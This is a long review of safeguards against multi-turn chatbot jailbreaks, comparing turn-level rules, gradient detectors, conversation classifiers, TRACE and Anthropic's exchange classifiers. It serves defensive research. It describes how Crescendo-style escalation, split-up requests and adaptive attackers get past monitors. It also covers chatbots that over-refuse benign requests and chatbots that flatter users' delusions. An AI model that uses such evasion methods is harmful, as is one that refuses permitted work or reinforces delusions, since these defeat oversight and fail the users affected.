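At first, longer conversations make the rule more useful, because its recall rises faster than its false-positive rate. The gap peaks at about 39 percentage points after roughly 54 messages, then shrinks as the rule starts to flag almost every conversation. To flag only 1% of benign 100-message conversations, the safeguard could wrongly flag no more than about one message in 10,000.

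The safeguard does worse if attacks are shorter than ordinary conversations. Crescendo usually needed fewer than ten exchanges. At the same rates, the safeguard would flag at least one message in 26% of attacks with ten user messages and in 63% of honest conversations with 100, so the rule would mostly be detecting long conversations.

Flags in real conversations tend to cluster, so fewer benign conversations contain a flag than the table suggests. But the false alarms repeatedly affect the same kinds of people, such as crime novelists.

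Counting flagged messages can help, as it might have in the Brooks case. If the operator acts only after two flags, the rule catches 81% of 100-message attacks but also flags 26% of benign conversations of the same length. A count gives the safeguard a simple memory of the conversation, so this result is consistent with the limit on judging single messages. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if two sources of text differ at all, a detector can tell them apart almost perfectly given enough independent samples. But messages in a conversation are not independent, and an attacker can choose the next message to look harmless.

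Averaging the scores can miss a persistent attacker. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that if every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many there are, so it never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll instead starts with the highest score and adds up to 0.45 as the share of suspicious messages rises, with extra points for signs such as several kinds of suspicious phrase. Four messages that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase then get a total of 0.95.

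In Corll's main test, this formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of about 10,000 benign conversations. Almost all of these attacks were artificial conversations built from known jailbreak phrases, which the underlying pattern matcher looks for. On a separate set of attacks in the style of Crescendo, the formula caught none. Corll treats such attacks as out of scope because their wording is innocuous. The pattern matcher finds nothing to match, so the formula has no scores above zero to add up.

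### A detector that reads gradients

A turn-level safeguard can use signals other than suspicious words. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector that uses a model's gradients. For any prompt and reply, the gradient describes how small changes to each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would change how likely that reply is.

The detector pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient. Xie and colleagues found that for certain parameters, unsafe prompts produce gradients that point in similar directions, while safe prompts do not. They needed only two safe and two unsafe example prompts to find these parameters and store a typical unsafe direction. The detector then scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

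This worked fairly well on single prompts. On XSTest, which uses 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones to test for excessive caution, the detector caught 95% of the unsafe prompts. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe, was 85.6%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, it caught 67% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 75%. Llama Guard, which Meta trained specifically for this kind of task, caught 83% on XSTest and 40% on ToxicChat.

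In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested the method on conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. Their version scores only the user's messages, before the chatbot replies, either one at a time, in overlapping windows of several messages, or all together. When there are several windows, the conversation gets the highest window score, so one suspicious window is enough to flag it.

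They report results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The total variation distance, $d$, also limits the AUC. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), no detector's AUC can exceed $\frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$, which is about 0.66 for the four messages about locks.

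Sheta and colleagues tested the detector with windows of three messages. It reached an AUC of 0.98 at separating 537 jailbreak conversations written by people from 183 benign conversations written by a language model. The AUC fell to 0.76 when they used 2,000 real conversations from WildChat as the benign set.

The effect on false alarms was much larger. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial benign conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. An operator who tuned the detector on artificial conversations and blocked whatever it flagged would therefore have blocked most of the real benign conversations.

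The table shows the AUC for different amounts of text, always against the real WildChat conversations. The Crescendo column covers 149 successful attacks that an automated tool carried out.

| User messages scored together | Attacks written by people | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Three | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Seven | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

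Scoring messages one at a time worked best on the attacks written by people. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real benign conversations, it caught 51% of these attacks. Many multi-turn attacks therefore contain a message that looks suspicious by itself. But the method did no better than guessing on successful Crescendo attacks.

### Why the detector got worse

The fall from 0.98 to 0.76 is mostly due to the easier comparison in the first test. Its artificial benign conversations were mostly two exchanges long and covered subjects such as cooking and travel in polished language. Real users also role-play, discuss sensitive subjects and write emotionally. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, which Sheta and colleagues left in because real traffic contains them. Some of the supposed false alarms may therefore have been correct.

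Adding context made the detector worse. In conversations with at least seven user messages, its AUC was 0.86 when it scored one message at a time and 0.74 when it scored them all together. This is probably because each harmless message adds its own gradient, which pulls the total away from the unsafe direction.

This result is compatible with Microsoft's finding that its detectors caught Crescendo more often when they received more of the conversation, although the two look opposite. Sheta and colleagues joined messages together and gave them to a method designed for single prompts, which is a crude way to use a conversation. *SpecGuard* (2026) lists several newer detectors designed to follow risk from turn to turn.

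Dilution doesn't always occur, even with this method. When Sheta and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was only 0.56 for single messages and 0.59 for all user messages together, so more context helped slightly. A threshold from one model also failed on the other.

Dilution can't fully explain the Crescendo results, because it can't affect a message that the detector scores alone. Sheta and colleagues found that the users in these attacks wrote in neutral, formal language and rarely stated the harmful request directly. The harmful content usually appeared in the chatbot's replies, which the detector wasn't given. Honest users in WildChat often wrote things that looked more dangerous than the attackers' messages. The attacks weren't designed to evade this detector, so attacks that were might be even harder to catch.

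Differences in length may also have lowered the Crescendo scores. The successful attacks averaged only 3.13 user messages, while more than half of the WildChat conversations had more than three. When a conversation's score is that of its highest-scoring window, a longer conversation has more chances to get a high one. This can't be the whole explanation, since the AUC was still 0.32 when the detector scored all the messages together as one window.

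Because the AUC is well below 0.5, treating low scores as suspicious instead of high ones would work against these Crescendo attacks. But it would let through the attacks written by people, which tend to score high, and an operator doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

We can't directly compare the two studies' results because Sheta and colleagues did not run a standard test on single prompts, and Xie and colleagues used an older model and different measures. But Sheta and colleagues' data accidentally include a useful comparison. The Crescendo tool crashed in 51 further attempts, leaving only the original harmful request as a single message. Including these requests raised the AUC for single messages from 0.50 to 0.59. Since the AUC is an average over attacks, the 51 direct requests must have had an AUC of about 0.83. The detector could therefore still recognize an open request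 for something harmful, even though it did no better than chance on the messages of an attacker who avoided making one.

### Checking the reply instead

Judging one message at a time limits a safeguard's ability to tell attackers from honest users, but it may not need to tell them apart. If the chatbot's answer about door locks contains working instructions for a break-in, a check on the reply can block it for both the man and the woman. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a system that withholds a reply if the text reads as harmful.

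Checking replies also avoids part of the problem in the gradient study. Sheta and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the Crescendo attacks, again with only the user's messages as input. It did even worse than their own detector, with an AUC of 0.14 when it scored one message at a time. They don't consider this a fair test, because Meta designed Llama Guard to read replies as well, and the harmful content was usually in the replies.

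They chose to check messages before the chatbot answers because a reply may do damage before a later check can stop it. In an ordinary chat, an operator can prevent this by holding each reply until it has been checked. This is harder if the chatbot can also run programs or send messages, because it may act before it finishes the reply.

A more basic problem is that some replies are harmful only in context. Suppose a chatbot writes, "You've thought about this carefully, and I think you should trust yourself." This is reasonable advice for someone choosing between two jobs, but it could be dangerous for someone who has spent two weeks explaining that impostors have replaced his family and now wants to confront them. A check that sees only the reply must score it the same way in both conversations, so it will either block ordinary encouragement or let the chatbot agree with a delusion again.

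Adding the user's latest message to the check solves the problem only if that message mentions the delusion. After two weeks of conversation, the user may just write, "So I should do it tonight?"

The same gap exists for attacks. Mishra and colleagues describe conversations in which a user asks a series of narrow technical questions and each answer is acceptable, but together the answers form a prohibited procedure. In a similar privacy example, harmless facts about a person, collected over many replies, make it possible to identify or target them. A check on single replies would find nothing to block in either case.

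Checks on individual replies are most useful when one reply contains all the harmful content, as it does when an attacker wants a finished text. They are weaker against drift in which a chatbot slowly reinforces a user's beliefs.

### When the whole transcripts match

A safeguard that reads the full conversation has more evidence, but the limit that applies to single messages also applies to whole transcripts. If an attacker and an honest user produce identical transcripts, no safeguard that reads only text can tell their intentions apart. It can still decide whether the conversation is dangerous and apply that decision to both users.

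How suspicious a safeguard should be of a transcript depends on how likely attackers and honest users each are to produce it. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about locks is planning a break-in. If attackers and honest users are equally likely to produce the transcript, the chance that the user is an attacker is still one in 1,000, and a safeguard that blocks it would stop 999 honest users for each attacker. Even if attackers were ten times as likely to produce it, the chance would be only about 1%.

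Information outside the transcript, such as the user's other conversations or a verified profession, could help in such cases. But honest users may have no relevant history, and an attacker can open a new account.

Long transcripts will rarely match word for word by chance, but an attacker can deliberately imitate an honest user, which makes the two kinds of conversation harder to tell apart. Imitation also restricts what the attacker can get. If he asks only what a new homeowner would ask, he should get only the kind of answer a homeowner gets, perhaps a general comparison of locks. To get more, he has to ask for something homeowners rarely want, which gives the safeguard some evidence. The same request also counts against the occasional homeowner who makes it out of curiosity.

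## Do safeguards that read the whole conversation do better?

Safeguards designed to read the whole conversation catch more multi-turn attacks than the alternatives, at least in their developers' own tests. But operators can't get the same improvement by passing the full transcript to an existing guard model. *DeepContext* tested four models on whole conversations and on the last five turns only, scoring them by F1, which combines recall with precision and has a maximum of 1. None did better with the whole conversation, and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.42 with it, compared with 0.51 on the last five turns.

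HighFlame, the company behind the comparison, was promoting its own detector, but the result fits the gradient study, in which harmless messages diluted the signal from suspicious ones. A detector therefore needs both access to the history and a good way to use it. In one design from 2026, the security company Zscaler built a separate classifier. In another, the TRACE project trained a chatbot to assess the conversation before each reply.

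### The Zscaler detector

Hu and colleagues, all at Zscaler, built their detector in two levels. At the first level, a small language model reads each turn separately, along with a marker that identifies the speaker. It produces one vector that summarizes the turn and another for each token in it.

At the second level, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) compares the turn summaries with one another, so it can detect, for example, that a user has returned to a subject the chatbot refused to discuss earlier. It also uses the individual tokens to check which words a turn contained. The detector then estimates the probability that the conversation is an attack and flags it at 50% or more. It does this after the user's latest message, without using the chatbot's reply to it.

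Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 5,856 attacks and 8,182 safe conversations. The average conversation had about nine turns, counting each message as one turn.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, flags if any of three analyses does | 47.1% | 5.8% |
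| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The Zscaler detector missed about 460 attacks and wrongly flagged about 230 safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about 1,270 and wrongly flagged about 475.

The comparison favors Zscaler's detector because it was trained on 98,626 labeled conversations, many of them similar to those in the test. The Claude models are general-purpose assistants. Hu and colleagues don't describe the prompt they used for these models, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

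Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, including any with the same first or last user message. They call the resulting test "out-of-distribution", which seems too strong because both sets draw on the same four collections of ordinary conversations and contain generated attacks of the same types.

### How much the detector gains from the conversation

Hu and colleagues also tested versions of the detector with parts removed.

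| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares turn summaries, but can't look back at the words | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks back at the words, but doesn't compare turn summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Averages the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

The averaging version is more informative than it may seem. It takes the mean of the turn summaries $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and applies a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Because the classifier is linear, its score can be rewritten:

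$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot s_t + b)$$

The version on the right-hand side scores each turn separately and averages the scores, so it works like a turn-level check with a very simple memory and ignores the order of the turns. It still caught about three quarters of the attacks, so most attacks in this test must contain turns that look suspicious by themselves. Some of those turns may be earlier replies in which the chatbot had already given in.

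The averaging version also came close to Claude Opus 4.7's recall and produced fewer false positives, even though Opus is a far more capable model. Training on similar attacks seems to have helped about as much as Opus's better understanding of conversations.

Comparing the turns raised recall to more than 90%, so the relations between turns contain useful evidence. But this version, which had no access to the words, wrongly flagged 5.1% of safe conversations. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra false positives to benign instructional conversations. Someone learning to bake bread might ask what yeast does, then how long dough should rise, and then why a loaf came out dense. These questions build on the replies and become more specific, as they would in a gradual escalation, and without the words a detector can't identify the subject as bread.

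Letting the detector look back at the words almost halved its false-positive rate. The drop is probably real, because five detectors with one to five layers at the second level all had false-positive rates between 2.6% and 3.0%. Their recall varied by about two points, so the 1.3-point gain in recall could be noise.

### Generated attacks and a short memory

More than half of the attacks in the test (3,211 of 5,856) came from Zscaler's own generated sets. Generating attacks lets researchers control how long a conversation runs and how fast it escalates. But generated attacks may share patterns of wording or structure, which a detector can learn without learning much about attackers.

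Hu and colleagues measured how much weight their detector gave to each turn. It concentrated on the opening of safe conversations but gave more weight to later user messages in attacks. At the word level, turn 21 received 16 times as much weight in attacks as in safe conversations. They suggest that the detector learned to recognize escalation.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. In 729 of the generated attacks, a single hostile message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation, so a detector could learn to give more weight to late turns without recognizing any gradual change. If the attacks in the sample were longer than the safe conversations, they would also have had more of these late turns.

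The detector also reads at most the last 24 turns, with up to 256 tokens from each, for a total of 6,144 tokens, or very roughly 4,500 English words. The limit rarely mattered in the test, where conversations averaged about 1,960 tokens. But Allan Brooks and ChatGPT wrote more than a million words, and the detector would have read less than half a percent of them at a time. It might still have noticed strange claims in the latest messages, but it couldn't have compared them with the harmless question about pi that started the conversation.

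*DeepContext* avoids a fixed window by using a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the conversation. Each new message $e_t$ (also a list of numbers) updates the previous summary $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \text{RNN}(h_{t-1}, e_t)$$

This method can process any number of turns, but the summary always has 2,048 numbers, so later messages may displace information about earlier ones. The longest attack in its test had 49 turns. On 210 attacks and 800 benign conversations, its recall was 83% and its precision was 86%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3.5%. Some false positives were complex requests for a model to use outside software, apparently because the detector misclassified technical instructions as an attack.

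### TRACE

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, changed the chatbot instead of adding a detector. Before each reply, their model writes a hidden, structured assessment of the conversation.

The model first lists any signs of manipulation, choosing from 11 types such as gradual escalation, a claim of authority, or an attempt to exploit an earlier concession. It then makes the best case that the user's purpose is benign and the best case that it is adversarial, and scores each case from 1 to 10. The scores are independent, so both can be high if the evidence is ambiguous.

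Finally, the model scores the conversation's risk from 1 to 5 and responds according to the score. At 1 or 2, it answers normally. A 3 means the conversation seems to be heading toward harm but the current question can still be answered safely, so the model gives general information and leaves out operational details. At 4 or 5, it declines or offers a safer alternative.

Miah and colleagues give an example of how weighing two interpretations can help. A composer asked for a short melody for an erotic film. STAIR, an earlier model that also reasons about safety before it replies, refused because of the film's subject. TRACE scored the benign interpretation 8 and the adversarial one 3, then suggested a melody.

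### Training the assessment

The training data came from 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were harmless but sensitive. Five existing attack programs, including Crescendo, produced the attacks. For the sensitive conversations, the researchers took harmless prompts and had a language model write up to three earlier exchanges that escalated toward each one. TRACE was therefore trained on some harmless conversations that looked like gradual escalation, which should make it less likely to treat every such conversation as an attack.

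Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments that the model learned to imitate. To check them, two graduate students assessed 200 examples themselves. Their agreement with each other on the right action was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One student's agreement with Claude was 0.82 and the other's was 0.81.

After this imitation stage, Miah and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses and training makes the better ones more likely. They scored each response in three ways:

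| Reward | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.3 | How close the model's score is to the label |
| Manipulation signs | 0.2 | Whether the model found the labeled signs without inventing others |
| Behavior | 0.5 | Mainly whether the reply suits the correct action |

The model loses twice as much reward for a risk score that is one point too low as for one that is one point too high, because missing an attack is the more dangerous mistake. But the behavior reward gives the same maximum penalty for refusing a benign request as for answering it with harmful content, so the model can't earn a good reward by refusing everything.

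The model generates eight responses to each conversation. For response $i$, the training signal $\hat{A}^{(i)}$ depends on how each reward $R_k^{(i)}$ compares with the average $\bar{R}_k$ for all eight:

$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \sum_k w_k\left(R_k^{(i)} - \bar{R}_k\right)$$

Suppose a response beats the average by 0.5 on the risk score and by 1 on behavior, but falls 0.5 below it on manipulation signs. Its signal is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. This is positive, so training makes similar responses more likely.

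### Familiar attacks and new ones

Miah and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with seven attack programs and 120 harmful requests they hadn't used in training. The average attack success rate was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the same model without a defense and 31.4% for STAIR, the best of the other defenses. A version of Llama Guard 3 that received the whole conversation reduced the rate only to 55.1%.

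Five of the seven attack programs had also produced TRACE's training data. Averaging these five separately from the other two shows how much that matters:

| Model | Five attack programs used in training | Two new attack programs |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 79.0% | 64.6% |
| STAIR | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| TRACE | 12.5% | 19.6% |

TRACE led STAIR by 22.7 percentage points on the familiar attack programs but by only 2.5 points on the new ones. With one of the new programs, 23 of the 120 harmful requests succeeded against TRACE and 24 against STAIR, although STAIR's training had included no multi-turn attacks. STAIR also did better against Crescendo, one of the familiar programs, which succeeded 10.0% of the time against STAIR and 14.2% against TRACE.

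TRACE still resisted the new attacks far better than the undefended model, so it must have learned something that applies beyond its training examples. But the new programs were not completely unfamiliar, since one of them uses a foot-in-the-door approach, which resembles Crescendo and corresponds to one of the 11 signs that TRACE checks for.

TRACE has a clearer advantage in avoiding over-refusal. It fully answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive prompts, about the same as the undefended model, while STAIR answered only 53.1%. Part of STAIR's safety therefore came from refusing many prompts it should have answered.

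However, both over-refusal tests, PHTest and XSTest, consist of single prompts. They show that TRACE can answer a sensitive question at the start of a conversation, but not whether it would still answer an honest user after ten increasingly sensitive messages. A novelist researching a fictional poisoning could be much more likely to be refused than one would expect from the 93.3% figure.

Miah and colleagues do have some evidence from longer conversations. TRACE found signs of manipulation in 4% of attacks at the first turn (here, a user message) and 85% by the seventh, but almost never in benign conversations. But the ordinary conversations in its training set avoided sensitive subjects. If the ones in this test did too, they were easy to recognize as harmless. The 600 sensitive conversations would have been a better test, but Miah and colleagues used them for training.

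### Classifiers and training at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defense against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's reply. The researchers found that attackers could get past the reply classifier with replies that made sense only alongside the request. They replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply in its full conversational context as the model writes it.

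In tests, people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. The researchers counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got usable answers to more than five. The old system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, while the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, a little under half the rate.

This is limited evidence for the value of context. At the old rate, the testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. If the discoveries were independent, they would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check replies than the old system did, so some of the improvement may come from the better model rather than the extra text.

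The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old system, so Anthropic added a first stage to cut the cost. In this stage, a simple classifier called a probe reads the activations that the chatbot already computes as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more expensive classifier, and the system combines the two classifiers' scores. This final version costs 3.5% as much to run as the old system.

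In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38% in earlier research, but they also report 0.073% for the old system they tested themselves, and the reduction from that figure is much smaller. The 0.05% is a refusal rate, not a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks.

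OpenAI has trained ChatGPT itself to make better use of context. In April 2026, the company wrote that it trains the model to set limits when a conversation starts to move toward threats or harm. In May, it reported that new training had improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. Increases from 2% to 3% and from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but they would mean very different things for someone in danger. The company also reports that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without its safety summaries of earlier conversations. This suggests the extra context didn't make everyday chats noticeably worse, but it can't show how the model treats honest people who discuss violence or suicide.

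### Cost, delay and early warning

| Design | Added cost or delay | When it can act | Attackers in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | A separate small model; no timings | After each user message | Fixed conversations |
| *DeepContext* | 19 milliseconds per turn | After each user message | Fixed conversations |
| Miah and colleagues | An average of 251 extra tokens in benign conversations and 521 under attack | Before each reply | Programs that adapt to the chatbot's replies |
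| Cunningham and colleagues | 3.5% of the cost of Anthropic's previous system | While the model writes the reply | People who adapt to the whole system |

Hu and colleagues save computing power by reading each turn separately. A transformer normally compares every token with every other, so a 6,144-token conversation takes about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Reading the same conversation as 24 separate turns of 256 tokens takes about 1.6 million, and the second level adds relatively little. An operator could also store the results for earlier turns and process only the new one.

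Apart from STAIR, TRACE probably causes the longest wait. If the model writes 50 tokens per second, its 251 extra tokens delay an ordinary reply by about five seconds. The delay is roughly twice as long during an attack, when it matters less. STAIR is slower in ordinary conversations, adding an average of 594 tokens.

A detector that can act after every message doesn't necessarily give an early warning. Hu and colleagues define an early-warning measure, the first turn at which the risk reaches the threshold, but report no results for it. *DeepContext* raised its first flag after an average of 4.24 turns, in a test where the median attack had seven turns. This average doesn't show how often the flag came before the first harmful reply.

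The average number of turns to detection is also a poor way to rank detectors. In the same comparison, Qwen3Guard took only 3.12 turns on average but caught just 36% of the attacks. A detector that catches only obvious attacks can look fast because the attacks it misses don't count toward its average.

Early warning also conflicts with avoiding false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues considered two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which later becomes harmful. A detector that warned during the opening would have to warn both users. Training that labels every token by how the conversation ends pushes the probe's score toward 50% throughout the shared opening. The researchers' training method instead allows the opening to be scored as harmless and concentrates on the part where harm appears. This should reduce false alarms, but the probe will not flag the conversation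 until it contains clearer evidence.

### Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

Zscaler's test used attacks from fixed conversations, so nobody could change a message after the detector flagged it. Hu and colleagues leave testing against adaptive attackers to future work. *DeepContext* has the same limitation. Real attackers can try something else when a safeguard stops them, so recall on fixed conversations may overstate how well either detector would work once deployed.

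TRACE's test was harder because the attack programs could respond to its replies. Each successful attack took more effort, from about 3 times as much for one program to 122 times for another. But the programs had no information about the signs TRACE looks for. Miah and colleagues warn that someone who knew the signs could write messages that avoid them or try to manipulate the assessment itself. They have released their model, code and data, which helps other researchers check the results but also makes such an attack easier to prepare.

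Anthropic's final system faced the most realistic attackers. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. No single method got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an undefended model would give.

Even this may underestimate a determined attacker. Experts outside the bounty program broke an earlier two-stage version with methods that worked across questions, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The tests also covered all kinds of attack, with no separate results for gradual escalation.

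### Intent or the shape of known attacks

*MultiTurnPSB* (2026) describes a medical-safety classifier prompted to identify the user's underlying intent rather than how the request is presented. It reads the full conversation at every turn and, if it detects a risk, adds a warning to the user's message before the chatbot reads it. But the classifier has only the transcript as evidence, so it still can't distinguish between users with different intents if their transcripts are identical.

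The Zscaler detector seems to recognize mainly the content and typical shape of known attacks. Its training data included similar attacks, and without the words of the conversation, it misclassified ordinary instruction as escalation. The detector can still be very useful to an operator, since many attackers reuse known methods. But a high score means that a conversation resembles past attacks, which is weaker than evidence that the user means harm.

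TRACE comes closer to inferring intent because it has to consider an innocent explanation. When its adversarial score was 5 or 6, its usual action shifted from declining to answering as the benign score, which reflects how plausible the innocent explanation is, rose from 2 to 8. But its lead was much smaller on new attack programs, which suggests that it partly learned how the familiar ones behave.

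To test whether a safeguard can distinguish intent from escalation, researchers could give it pairs of conversations that escalate in the same way, one from an attacker and one from an honest user. The honest conversations would have to be new to the safeguard, and some would have to be real. If the safeguard flagged both kinds at the same rate, it would be responding to the escalation alone.

A better estimate of intent would not solve natural drift, however. If someone sincerely believes that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission to him, TRACE could correctly conclude that he isn't trying to manipulate it. It would then probably give the conversation a low risk score, and its instructions for low scores are to answer fully without unrequested warnings. The model must also consider whether its earlier replies have already moved toward harm, but both interpretations it must score are about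 the user's purpose, so neither covers an honest user whom the chatbot is leading into danger.

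## Do the tests include natural drift, and what do false alarms cost?

The main datasets for testing multi-turn safeguards contain attacks and harmless conversations, but no conversations labeled as natural drift. Excellent results on these tests therefore don't show whether a detector can detect drift. The tests can also make false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice, because attacks probably make up a much larger share of the tests than of real conversations.

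### Where the datasets fall on the grid

The table sorts the conversations in each dataset by intent and outcome, and natural drift belongs in the last column. MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks) is the gradient study's set of human-written attacks. The last two rows are studies designed to examine chatbot behavior, not to test detectors.

| Dataset | Malicious intent | No malicious intent, harmless output | No malicious intent, harmful output |
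|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler test set | 5,856 | 8,182 | None labeled |
| TRACE training data | 4,000 | 3,000 | None labeled |
| MHJ | 537 | None | None |
| SafeDialBench, as used by Zscaler | 408 | None | None |
| DelusionEval | None | None | 589 |
| EUDAIMONIA, multi-turn set | None | None | 229, mostly mild |

The "malicious intent" column combines successful and failed attacks because the datasets differ in whether they count failures. Hu and colleagues kept each source's definition in their test set. They took 408 dialogues of 6 to 16 messages from SafeDialBench, a 2025 benchmark of gradual boundary-pushing, and labeled them all jailbreaks. Newer attack collections, such as *MultiBreak* and *MT-JailBench*, also begin with an attacker's goal.

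Examples of drift exist, but mostly in research on what chatbots write. In the research on safeguards, Mishra and colleagues use labels that could cover drift, because the labels don't depend on intent.

The gap exists partly because attacks are easier to produce. Researchers can tell a person or a model to play an attacker, and they know the intent because they assigned it. They can't tell someone to drift into harm, because a user following that instruction would be doing it on purpose. To study drift, they have to collect conversations from people who were harmed, as DelusionEval did, or let users without a harmful goal talk and then search for bad outcomes.

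### How a labeling rule hides drift

In the Zscaler training data, harmful output is labeled an attack only if the user obtained it through manipulation. A conversation that drifts naturally into harmful output is therefore labeled "safe", as a harmless conversation would be.

Labeling drifted conversations as safe can make a better detector look worse. Suppose that 100 of the 8,182 "safe" test conversations had drifted into harm. A detector that wrongly flags 230 of the others and misses all 100 has a false-positive rate of 2.8%. A second detector that flags the same 230 and also catches all 100 has a rate of 4.0%. Anyone comparing these rates would choose the first. If the same labels appear in the training data, the detector learns to give drift a low score.

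The safe part of the test includes 2,800 real conversations from WildChat and 666 from ShareGPT, a collection contributed by ChatGPT users. Hu and colleagues use these conversations as examples of normal interaction and describe no check for harmful replies. EUDAIMONIA found flattery and other worrying behavior in WildChat, so the drift cell may contain some mislabeled conversations. The most serious kind of drift is probably rare among them, since most of the test conversations are short.

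TRACE has a related problem. Miah and colleagues trained their model to imitate the original chatbot's replies in 2,400 ordinary training conversations. They chose subjects that weren't sensitive, which should exclude most delusions and crises. But a chatbot can flatter a user about anything, and the model would learn to copy any flattery in those replies.

### Why hard negatives don't fill the gap

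Hard negatives are conversations that look suspicious but end harmlessly, and as in natural drift, the user is innocent. Hard negatives test whether a detector can avoid false alarms. Catching drift is the opposite task, because the detector has to flag a conversation that has gone wrong even though the user looks innocent.

About 15% of the safe conversations in the Zscaler test (1,246 of 8,182) are hard negatives, which were generated to be difficult. They include 388 conversations structured like attacks, 278 long conversations, 190 discussions of security testing and 390 short chats with polite follow-ups. Hu and colleagues added the polite chats because detectors can confuse a user's thanks with an attacker's messages after a refusal. But a user who thanks a chatbot for confirming a delusion may write similar messages. A detector that learns to ignore politeness and length will do better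 on the hard negatives but may do worse on drift.

The 600 sensitive conversations in the TRACE data can't represent drift either. Before building each one, Miah and colleagues had a language model confirm that a safe chatbot should answer the final request.

A closer test would use pairs of conversations with identical user messages. The chatbot would stay cautious in one and gradually adopt the user's delusion in the other. A detector that relied on signs of a malicious user would score both the same.

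### Do judges agree about harm?

To label conversations by outcome, researchers need judges who agree on what is harmful. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) measured this agreement in *ADVERSA*, a small experiment published in March. A model fine-tuned to act as an attacker had up to ten rounds per conversation to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2 to meet one of five harmful objectives. The experiment included one conversation for each pairing of model and objective, 15 in total.

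The same three models also served as judges, scoring each reply from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for complete, usable help. An attack counted as successful if at least two judges scored a reply 4 or higher. Four attacks succeeded, and all three judges agreed each time.

Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was hard (1) or soft (2), which doesn't affect the result. For example, when GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email, two judges scored the refusal 1, while Gemini scored it 2 because the reply had acknowledged the subject. But Owiredu-Ashley reports that in several rounds without a jailbreak, relying on one judge would have produced an error. He seems to use "error" to mean a departure from the joint verdict, because the experiment has no human scores to show which judge was right.

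This is weak evidence that the judges agree about multi-turn harm. Three of the four attacks succeeded in the first round, so most of the judges' agreement was about replies to a single message. The judges also saw only the objective and the current reply, so they couldn't detect harm that builds up over several replies.

The method doesn't transfer to natural drift, because there is no harmful objective to score a reply against. Judges may also disagree more about the harm that drift produces, because it is harder to agree on when warmth becomes excessive than on whether a phishing email is harmful. In EUDAIMONIA, for example, two judges differed widely on how often replies used hooks to keep the user chatting.

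### Attackers that turn friendly

Simulated attackers can also drift. In Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary runs of up to 30 rounds, the attacker gradually abandoned its objective after about 15 rounds and copied the chatbot's cooperative tone. By rounds 20 to 30, it was thanking the chatbot for its "thoughtful insights".

He suggests this happened because the attacker had trained on single-turn examples, while the conversation contained more and more polite text. For the main experiment, he cut the limit to ten rounds and told the attacker not to compliment the chatbot or copy its tone.

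If the attacker stops attacking halfway through a 30-round test, the chatbot can look safer than it is, because it appears to have resisted 30 rounds of attack but faced only about 15. Salmani and Lewis's simulated users may have become somewhat less hostile in the same way.

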